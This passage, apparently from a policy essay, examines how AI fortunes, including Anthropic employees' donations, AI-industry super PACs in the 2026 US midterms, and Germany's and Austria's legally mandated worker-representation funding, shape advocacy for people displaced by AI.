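An employee might put Anthropic shares in a donor-advised fund. KSL reports that Anthropic works with vendors of these funds, such as Daffy. The charity that runs the fund becomes the legal owner, so the employee can't take the shares back. The employee recommends grants, and the charity usually makes them. This is more binding than the founders' pledge, but the fund has no deadline or annual payout requirement, so the employee could claim a tax deduction in 2027 and recommend the first grant in 2047. These funds give mainly to other charities, so they are hard to use for a union and can't be used for an election campaign.

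An Anthropic employee with a demanding job and a sudden fortune may ask an adviser where to give the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names four organizations that advise AI safety donors or pool their money: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. The adviser's staff decide which groups to investigate. The employee makes the final choice, unless the money goes into a pooled fund, in which case the staff make that choice too.

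Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but suggested that relationships with their advisers might matter more. A group that wants a grant will learn what the advisers like, though it can still refuse the money or ignore its funder's preferences if it can afford to.

People displaced by AI have no vote at any of these steps. Most foundations don't give them one either, but Humanity AI's open call at least requires that the people affected set a project's goals. An Anthropic employee could impose a similar condition, though nothing in the arrangement encourages them to.

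Much of the money may not go to anything related to AI. Many of these donors are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where each dollar does the most good. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which effective altruists helped make prominent, recommends malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements for children in poor countries. By that standard, buying bed nets is probably a better use of money than paying organizers in American offices. This is a reasonable view of charity and may save many lives, but it gives office workers little reason to expect that AI fortunes will pay for their representation.

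The founders' other donations may also go to causes other than advocacy. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children. The program gives children some assets, but it doesn't provide an organization that can bargain or lobby for anyone.

### Coefficient Giving and its Facebook fortune

Coefficient Giving, the largest of the advisers, started with money that Dustin Moskovitz made in an earlier technology boom as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2010 his wife, Cari Tuna, left journalism to give most of their wealth away. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* describes how others in philanthropy told her to follow her passions. She thought donors who did that would miss some of the best opportunities to help, so the couple founded a research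 organization, Open Philanthropy, to look for them. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and formally opened its advice to other large donors.

Coefficient Giving still gets most of its money from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, twice what Humanity AI has promised over five years. Coefficient Giving's influence extends well beyond the couple's own fortune because it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give.

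Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It says many of its main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let a grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This encourages groups to find other donors, but a group that Anthropic's employees overlook could lose both their donations and the Good Ventures money those donations would have let it accept.

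*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues for splitting this power between organizations. Colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, and separate funders are more likely to back different ideas. A dominant funder can also fail suddenly. Charities relied on the FTX Foundation until FTX collapsed in 2022, and some then faced demands to return their grants. Anthropic is a real business, so a crash in its share price wouldn't create the same legal trouble, but it could still leave grantees without next year's budget.

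Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, though they haven't disclosed which nonprofit. This was a meaningful sacrifice, given the rise in the share price. Some conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, so the value of any Meta shares the couple still own depends partly on AI too.

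Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and is another prominent funder of AI safety work, has a similar conflict. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which valued the company at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The size of his stake isn't public, and Tallinn says later rounds diluted it considerably. His stake could still be worth a very large amount, because Anthropic is now worth about 2,400 times its 2021 valuation. A $10 million investment in that round would be worth about $8 billion today, even if dilution had cut the investor's percentage by two-thirds.

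### How sincere donors could favor their own company

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies review major AI companies' safety claims. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has noted that many Anthropic employees have ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews. The policy says reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a nonprofit that owns no shares can still depend on donations from shareholders.

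This money can favor Anthropic even if every donor is sincere and nobody directs where it goes. People who thought a careful company should build advanced AI were more likely to take a job at Anthropic than people who thought nobody should build it. The shares they received became valuable, and now they are looking for charities to fund. They will probably like groups that test models, study how to make AI follow instructions, or write safety standards that companies can adopt. They will often think that groups seeking to halt development or impose binding limits are mistaken, so the groups that would hurt Anthropic most can end up with the least money.

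When donors rely on the same adviser, a small bias can become much larger. Suppose 1,000 employees have $1 million each to give, and 60% of them prefer funding safety tests to funding campaigns for binding limits. If everyone follows their own view, the campaigns get $400 million. If everyone hands the decision to one adviser who shares the majority's view, the campaigns may get nothing until the testing groups have all the money they can use.

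Giving the shares away doesn't remove the founders' interest in their price either. If a law cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledge would lose $11.2 billion. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, a founder who planned to give it everything could tell themselves that the law would prevent the charity from saving over two million lives. A generous owner may therefore find it harder than a selfish one to see a conflict between their money and the public interest.

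Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, one of the groups calling for a halt, thinks this bias already affects funding. She has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, quotes the accusation without including a reply, though the article does quote Coefficient Giving on its plans to work with more donors.

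The absence of a grant is weak evidence of a funder's motive. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) lists other reasons why Open Philanthropy left some work unfunded: foundations can't pay for political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem under American influence, and some groups fell below Open Philanthropy's standard. PauseAI US could be one of those groups, though a funder's idea of quality may reflect its view of what needs doing. Comparing groups with similar staff and results, only some of which call for binding limits, would give better evidence.

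### Predictions for the next five years

In early 2026, a writer in the effective altruism movement drew three predictions from the selection argument. The first is that money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. The second is that groups that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will see below-average funding growth. The third is that the budget of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and refuses some industry money, will grow more slowly than those of testing groups closer to Anthropic unless METR finds substantial support from governments or other outside sources. The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

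The 40% prediction could easily come true without proving much. If everyone else gave $1.5 billion a year, Anthropic money would reach 40% at $1 billion a year, only about 1.3% of the $76 billion in estimated employee pledges and matches. The prediction may also be hard to check. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which collects public information on who funds the field, warns that its figures are often best guesses and that some money may appear in more than one row.

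METR's budget would be an ambiguous test of whether donors punish critics, because a group that turns down money will usually grow more slowly than one that takes it, even if donors don't punish it. The prediction about binding limits is the most useful of the three. Researchers could strengthen it by following the same groups before and after they first called for such limits, which would partly separate the effect of calling for limits from the quality of the group.

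Many of Anthropic's early employees probably cared about AI safety before they had any shares, and some would probably have funded the same groups with money from another employer. If so, they are funding what they believe in and are not hypocrites, but a group that depends on them still has reason to hesitate before publishing something that could cost the donors billions.

Other funders are also growing. Governments now pay for AI safety institutes, and large foundations such as MacArthur have started to fund work on AI. If these funders grow fast enough, a group that loses the support of Anthropic's staff could turn to them instead. So far the private alternatives are small. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year, much of which isn't for AI safety, is a tenth of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026.

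Some people do pay for limits on their own industry. Tallinn invested in Anthropic but also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 call for a pause. Anthropic and some of its employees have given money to political efforts that support AI regulation. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their wealth to improve their own industry, since they know it well. He also warned that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable.

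These examples show that owning AI shares doesn't make someone oppose every limit on AI. But many of the limits that AI safety donors support are meant to stop AI systems from causing disasters or escaping control. An owner can want those limits and still dislike a law that gives workers a share of AI profits or a veto over layoffs. Only grants to groups that demand measures like these would be evidence that Anthropic's donors would fund representation even when AI owners stand to lose from it.

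### Groups that turn the money down

An advocacy or testing group can protect itself by refusing some donors. METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually much stricter in practice and has declined donations to remain impartial and to look impartial. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses contributions from companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI and currently refuses personal gifts from their employees.

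Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from those developers' employees when Transformer reported on them in March 2026. A group without a published policy may still refuse some donations, but outsiders can't look up which ones.

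METR's policy makes sense for an organization that depends mainly on people believing its test results. But a small group that organizes workers may have no other donor, and refusing $200,000 could leave it with no staff. Its members might reasonably prefer an organizer paid from AI shares to no organizer, as long as the group publishes where the money came from and the donor can't cancel the rest of the grant over a campaign it dislikes.

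Refusing money from Anthropic employees also works less well when the money passes through an adviser. Tarbell doesn't accept donations directly from Anthropic employees, but it takes money from Coefficient Giving, which invites outside donors to add to its funds. If Anthropic employees contribute to those funds, a group that wants to avoid their money will have to ask Coefficient Giving which donors paid for the group's grant.

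## AI companies and investors as election funders: the 2026 US midterms

US charities can't spend money on elections, so AI companies and investors fund election spending through other kinds of organization. Two networks funded mostly by the technology industry spent about $117 million on the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation of AI and Public First wanted stricter rules, so AI money funded both sides. If AI owners will fund advocates who restrain their competitors, people who lose out to AI might find funding within the industry.

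### How the networks work

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, which says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Other early supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway, according to Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*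 (2026) puts the total raised by October at more than $140 million.

Leading the Future's network copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to elect friendly candidates in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that Leading the Future's ads focus on whatever is likely to move voters, such as immigration or the economy, and may not mention AI. A politician who proposes a strict AI law can therefore face millions of dollars of ads about unrelated issues.

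Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, two former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. By the end of June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The two networks have nearly the same structure:

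| Type of organization | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for both parties | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The nonprofits fall under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which lets them lobby without the limits that apply to charities and do some election work, as long as it isn't their main activity. Super PACs have to name their donors, but these nonprofits generally don't. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it wouldn't identify. Six people had given to the super PACs openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research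 at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

Transformer called the secrecy ironic, because Public First Action's top policy issue is accountability and transparency. The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the network as a funder. Carson has said the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies, but outsiders can't tell how much of the election money came from people who own AI shares.

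### What Anthropic's $40 million can pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The first gift could not be spent on elections, though many news outlets reported it as money for election ads. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention the ban on election spending. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the ban became public only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions.

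The July announcement was much clearer. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were only for the nonprofit's public education and policy work, and that the group can't use them to influence elections at any level of government. Public First Action can therefore spend the $40 million on ads about AI policy or on lobbying for a bill, but it can't use the money to tell people to vote for a candidate or give it to its super PACs for that purpose.

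The line between the two is blurry, however. In its ads, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. An ad like this can count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, even though it could also help a congressman in an election year.

The restricted money may also help the election effort indirectly. Lawyers usually interpret the rule about a nonprofit's main activity to mean that election work must make up less than half its spending, though the tax authorities could take a stricter view. Under the usual interpretation, if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have to spend some of those donors' money on education to stay under the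 limit.

In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that can donate directly to candidates' campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it through voluntary contributions, which the law caps at $5,000 per person per year.

### State laws or one national framework

The networks disagree most about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, launched a $10 million advertising campaign for one in late 2025, Gizmodo reported. The nonprofit has also opposed state-level rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would preempt them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

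Public First has fought preemption. According to Anthropic, Public First Action works with politicians who oppose preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be a natural part of any comprehensive approach Washington adopted. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) concludes that the groups aren't complete opposites. Both accept some regulation and want to protect children online.

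Preemption matters to workers because most of the AI laws they have won are state laws. Public First was on the same side as the unions that asked Congress to leave states free to go further than federal rules. But unions and AI safety groups could disagree over the terms of a deal. Congress could, for example, offer strict safety tests for the most powerful models in exchange for overriding every state AI law. Public First might count this as a success, while California workers could lose a law that stops employers from relying solely on AI to fire them.

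### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of powerful AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

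Leading the Future says it doesn't oppose state AI laws as such and points out that it supported the final RAISE Act. But it did so only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version. Other state legislators could conclude that passing a mild law is safe but that proposing a tougher one might draw opposition at their next election.

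Bores lost despite having almost twice as much money on his side. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent anything, so the result doesn't show that the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat. His defeat also wasn't a vote against regulating AI. Leading the Future opposed Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

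The attack also helped its opponents raise money. Of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by June 30, $20 million came in the last ten days, around the time of the primary. Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry super PACs' attacks on candidates who favor regulation. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said that Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning had prompted him to give. He had watched crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and didn't want a rich opponent to frighten politicians into silence about AI. Eliosoff wasn't displaced by AI and doesn't need a union, so he is a good example of a patron who gives because he sees the other side as dangerous.

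### Why the spending totals disagree

Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. But Stan, citing the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, gives a total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, which is $38 million less than the other two figures combined.

Much of the gap probably comes from what federal filings cover. A super PAC has to report what it spends to support or oppose a named candidate for Congress. Build American AI's ads for a national framework don't support a candidate, so they wouldn't appear in a tally of House and Senate races. The same applies to Public First Action's $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).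 Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which a tally of congressional races would leave out. Staff, polling and overheads would widen the gap further.

The Bores race has a similar but smaller gap. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a combined $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, almost $2 million less than the usual figure of $15 million.

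If Leading the Future raised $140 million, spent $54 million on the midterms and kept just over $20 million, around $65 million is unaccounted for. Issue advertising could explain some of the gap, and some of the $140 million may have been pledges that were never paid.

These are large sums for single-issue groups, but Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election. Even the higher total for the two AI networks is about a quarter of that.

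### The November results

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the two rates aren't comparable and don't show which group spent its money better.

If a candidate in a safe seat has a 95% chance of winning and one in a close race has a 50% chance, a network that backs 40 safe candidates and eight in close races should expect about 42 winners out of 48. A network that backs three safe candidates and 14 in close races should expect about 10 out of 17. These made-up mixes produce almost exactly the real results, even if no advertisement changed a vote. The actual mixes may be different, but a high success rate can simply mean that a donor chose candidates who were going to win anyway.

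Donors have reasons to back likely winners. A new member of Congress may be more willing to meet with a group that supported them, and losing candidates can't vote on AI bills. But a win in a safe seat is weak evidence of how voters respond to AI money. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending before the final week had gone to contested general election races.

Individual races are more informative, though they don't all support the same conclusion. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado. They will bring that experience to a Congress that hasn't passed such a law. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million and NDTV Profit at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost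 to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline," even though the state is heavily Republican.

Some of the winners may also disappoint Leading the Future's donors. Donalds supported state AI regulations that the donors oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Even so, a group that mainly wants to prevent strict rules doesn't need every winner's support. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law that overrides state laws, which would need 60 votes too. If each side can only block the other, the state laws stay in place.

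### What limited the industry's money

Public opinion was probably the strongest limit. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, but it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

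This is better news for diffuse interests than Olson's theory suggests. Voting takes little effort, so millions of people can punish a candidate without an organization to collect their money. But few voters will read a 200-page bill or notice an exemption that someone adds the night before a vote. The industry's lobbyists will still be in Washington after voters have moved on to other subjects, and they will often meet little resistance unless someone pays for staff to oppose them.

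Employees also had some power over the money. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but withdrew after what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from OpenAI's staff over the Bores race. Curi says the internal revolt was part of the reason. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, who can threaten to leave, so executives have more reason to care about their opinions than about a call center worker's. That pressure will weaken if AI takes over much of the research.

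Ron Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named donors, distanced himself from the network in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Losing him is a setback for a network that wants to work with both parties. Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats rather than joining the network's opponents, so he may have objected more to the network's reputation than to its aims.

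Both withdrawals hurt a group that opposes strict regulation, but a donor to Public First could withdraw just as suddenly. Neither network has members who pay regular dues or gives displaced workers a vote.

### What rivalry among AI owners pays for

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and their rivalry helped bring in money to support regulation. Anthropic's $40 million and the $1 million from Amodei, one of its owners, went to a network that opposed one with close ties to OpenAI. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) quotes the White House official David Sacks accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." On this view, Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

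Anthropic answers that the rules it supports would mean more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The second point is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it doesn't rule out an advantage over OpenAI or Google, which build equally powerful models. But many of Public First's known donors come from the AI safety community and seem sincerely afraid of disasters.

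Competing owners will pay for only a limited set of rules, whether or not the owners are sincere. In the earlier example, a rule costs each of five AI firms $1 billion a year, so all five have a reason to oppose it. Now suppose one of them already does most of what the rule requires. Complying costs that firm only $200 million a year, and it gains $500 million in profit from rivals that struggle to adapt. The firm comes out $300 million a year ahead and can afford to fund a campaign for the rule.

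By contrast, a tax that took 10% of every AI company's profits for the public would cost each firm in proportion to what it earns and give none an advantage over the others, so all five would again share the same interest. A law that made it harder to replace workers with AI would also reduce sales across the industry, though perhaps not equally for each company. Rivalry can lead owners to fund rules that separate careful owners from careless ones, but it gives them no reason to fund a transfer of power or money from all of them to everyone else.

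The networks' platforms fit this pattern. In its launch statement, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that unduly constrain or delay AI development. The statement describes ordinary people mainly as workers and consumers who will benefit from growth, and it includes no call for workers to have a say in how their employers use AI. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) quotes one of the group's leaders promising a framework that "creates jobs for American workers."

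In February, Anthropic listed four priorities that it shared with Public First Action. It wanted more transparency from developers of the most powerful models, a strong federal framework that wouldn't simply override state laws, limits on exporting AI chips to rival countries, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it went further and called for independent evaluation of dangerous models and civil penalties for companies that break safety rules. It also said governments should be able to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

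These measures would partly address the loss of influence to AI systems, since Anthropic warned in its February statement about systems that act outside their users' control. They would also restrain the owners of AI, because a government that can block a product has real power over the product's owner. But a company could comply with all the measures and still sell software that replaces most office workers, keep the profits, and spend some of that money on politics. Anthropic said it wanted to promote job growth, but none of the four priorities would give displaced people a share of AI profits or a right to bargain over automation. Export controls might even make American AI owners more powerful by holding back their Chinese competitors.

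So neither network opposed the loss of influence to AI owners. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and treats donors from both companies as part of one small group that has given over $180 million to political organizations. It argues that spending on this scale drowns out the public, including people who worry about losing their jobs. Grouping the donors together understates their disagreement over safety, on which Public First was much closer to what most voters say they want. But the paper is right that voters heard from two groups of AI owners about how to regulate the industry, and neither suggested that the industry should have less money to spend on elections.

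### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, which belongs to neither network, was the group that came closest to opposing AI owners' power. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology employees, labor unions and parents (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its nonprofit, about a twentieth of what the two larger networks said they had raised.

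Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* says that the most powerful technology ever built "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of unaccountable billionaires." It describes a coalition of union members worried about their jobs, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives who have spent decades fighting corporate power. The coalition asks for rules, accountability and a government that represents the public. These demands go beyond safety tests but fall short of a claim on AI profits.

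In October the group announced $1.2 million in ads against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Some Democrats complained that attacking Democrats could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI. That worry is reasonable in a close race between the parties, but Gomez's opponent was a democratic socialist.

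An organization that can criticize Leading the Future's Democrats as well as its Republicans has some independence from both parties. It is more independent of AI owners than Public First is, because unions and parents don't need AI shares to rise. The independence of its technology employees is less clear. They know the industry well and have already embarrassed an executive into keeping $25 million, but some of them are paid partly in shares of the companies they want to restrain. If AI replaces them, they will have more reason to give but less money, and the unions that help fund the group will be losing dues at the same time.

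## Governments: public money and legally required funding for workers' voice

Donors to the 2026 election networks could stop giving whenever they liked, and some did. A government can fund advocates from its own budget or, unlike a private donor, pass a law requiring employers or workers to fund them. A legal duty to pay stays in force until parliament repeals it, which makes it more secure than a grant that a minister can quietly leave out of next year's budget. Germany and Austria have relied on such duties for decades, and employees in both countries now use the representation this pays for to deal with AI.

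### Germany makes employers pay

Employees in a German workplace can elect a works council, which is separate from the union and negotiates with management on their behalf. Section 40 of the Works Constitution Act (in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation) requires the employer to pay the council's expenses, and section 41 prohibits collecting contributions from employees. This is almost the reverse of the US ban on employers' money for unions. German law reduces the risk of dependence by making the money a legal debt, so an employer can't withhold it when the council displeases management.

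The employer also pays for council members' time. A workplace with 200 to 500 employees must release one member from ordinary duties on full pay, and a workplace with 9,001 to 10,000 must release 12. If a workplace with 5,000 employees lost 30% of them to AI, the number of released members would fall only from seven to six, whereas the union in the earlier example lost 44% of its dues. But a workplace with fewer than 200 employees doesn't have to release anyone full-time, so a company that runs mostly on AI might never have to.

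In 2021 Germany extended these rights to AI. A works council that wants outside advice normally has to show that it needs an expert. The amended section 80(3) removes that requirement when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer can't dispute the need. The Bundesrat's *Drucksache 271/21* (2021), the government's bill, also made clear that councils keep their rights over the planning of work when the plans involve AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on details such as which expert to hire and the fee.

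An expert who charges €1,500 a day for eight days would cost €12,000, or €24 per employee in a workplace of 500. If employees were asked to contribute voluntarily, some could leave the bill to others and still benefit. The law avoids this free-rider problem without relying on a donor.

### How often councils use the right

*Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on surveys of managers at 385 workplaces in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and on interviews with more than 220 works councils each year. Only 16% of the councils had used their right to an AI expert in 2024, and 17% in 2025. Over the same year, the share of workplaces regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50% to 62%.

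Among councils in workplaces that use AI, the share that said they had enough outside advice fell from 47% to 33%, even though the share that had used outside consultants to learn about AI rose from 12% to 26%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that councils now need help with particular systems and are no longer satisfied with general advice.

Employers and councils also argue about what counts as AI. In 2025, 28% of councils reported such a dispute, up from 22%. One possible reason is that employers may not have to pay for an expert to examine a program if they can call it ordinary software.

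Councils have still made progress. The number of surveyed workplaces with an agreement specifically about AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the 160 workplaces that took part in both years, it rose from two to 12, so the increase doesn't just come from surveying different workplaces. The survey can't show whether the experts helped bring about these agreements. It also covered only workplaces with a works council and at least 50 employees, in industries likely to use AI. Most German workplaces have no council, so the people who work there don't benefit from the right to an expert.

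Employers take the councils' powers seriously. The law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns companies that the councils' rights may significantly affect the timelines of AI projects. Bitkom, Germany's technology industry association, told parliament that existing rules on AI were sufficient and asked it to narrow councils' rights over technology that can monitor employees.

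A works council is not allowed to call a strike, and it represents only the people in one company. It can negotiate over an AI system in the claims department, but it can't run a national campaign for a tax on AI profits. Of the workplaces that reported productivity gains from AI, 40% were using them to save on staff. If that leads to large layoffs, a works council can't prevent them, though it can usually obtain compensation.

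### Austria's levy on wages

Austria's Chamber of Labor represents employees nationally, alongside the unions. Nearly all employees are members by law and elect its assemblies every five years. They fund the chamber through a compulsory levy, which Jusline's *§ 61 AKG Deckung der Kosten* limits to 0.5% of wages up to a ceiling. Employers deduct the levy from each paycheck and send it to the social insurance funds, which pass it to the chamber.

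The sums are large for a country of nine million people. Kontrast, an outlet with links to the Social Democrats, reports that the chamber received about €608 million in 2023 and had just over four million members, of whom about 803,000 were exempt from paying. Paying members therefore contributed about €190 each on average. Freiheitliche Wirtschaft's *FW-Langthaler* (2026), a statement by the business wing of the far-right Freedom Party, puts the 2024 figure at about €653 million. Austrian employees paid more for their own representation in one year than the ten foundations in Humanity AI promised to give over five years.

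The same €190 from each of the roughly 147 million US workers would raise about €28 billion a year. But a US version would face a serious constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that public employees can't be made to pay fees to a union.

According to Arbeiterkammer's *Die arbeitenden Menschen verdienen eine starke Stimme*, the chamber used its money in 2024 to hold 2.4 million consultations, represent members in 92,000 disputes in and out of court, and write 1,200 opinions on laws. It says it obtained €824 million for members that year, and AK Wien's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* gives €948 million for 2025. These are the chamber's own figures, and they mostly measure its help to individuals, such as winning unpaid overtime, which is valuable but doesn't change who controls AI.

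The 1,200 opinions are closer to what people losing influence to AI would need, because few of them will read a draft law. The chamber can also pay for research that embarrasses the state. Its Upper Austrian branch funded *Der AMS-Algorithmus* (2020), a study by Doris Allhutter and colleagues. The study examined a system that Austria's public employment service had designed to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, and criticized it for reproducing disadvantages that groups such as women already faced. Unemployed people would have struggled to commission the study themselves, and the employment service had little reason to.

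*Wenns drauf ankommt* (2025), published by the Chamber of Labor (Arbeiterkammer), describes the chamber as the counterweight to well-funded corporate lobbies. But Freiheitliche Wirtschaft puts the 2025 income of the business chambers, which also have compulsory membership, at nearly €1.4 billion, more than twice the Chamber of Labor's 2024 income. Even so, displaced workers could expect a far larger funding gap with AI companies if both sides relied on voluntary donations.

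### What could end the levy

Nobody can opt out of the levy, but parliament can reduce or abolish it. In June 2026 the Freedom Party (FPÖ), which won the most votes in Austria's 2024 election, demanded that parliament abolish the levy without replacement and called the chamber an extended arm of the Social Democrats (FPÖ, 2026). In another statement, the party complained that the chamber gives around €1 million a year to the Momentum Institute, a left-leaning think tank (FPÖ, 2026).

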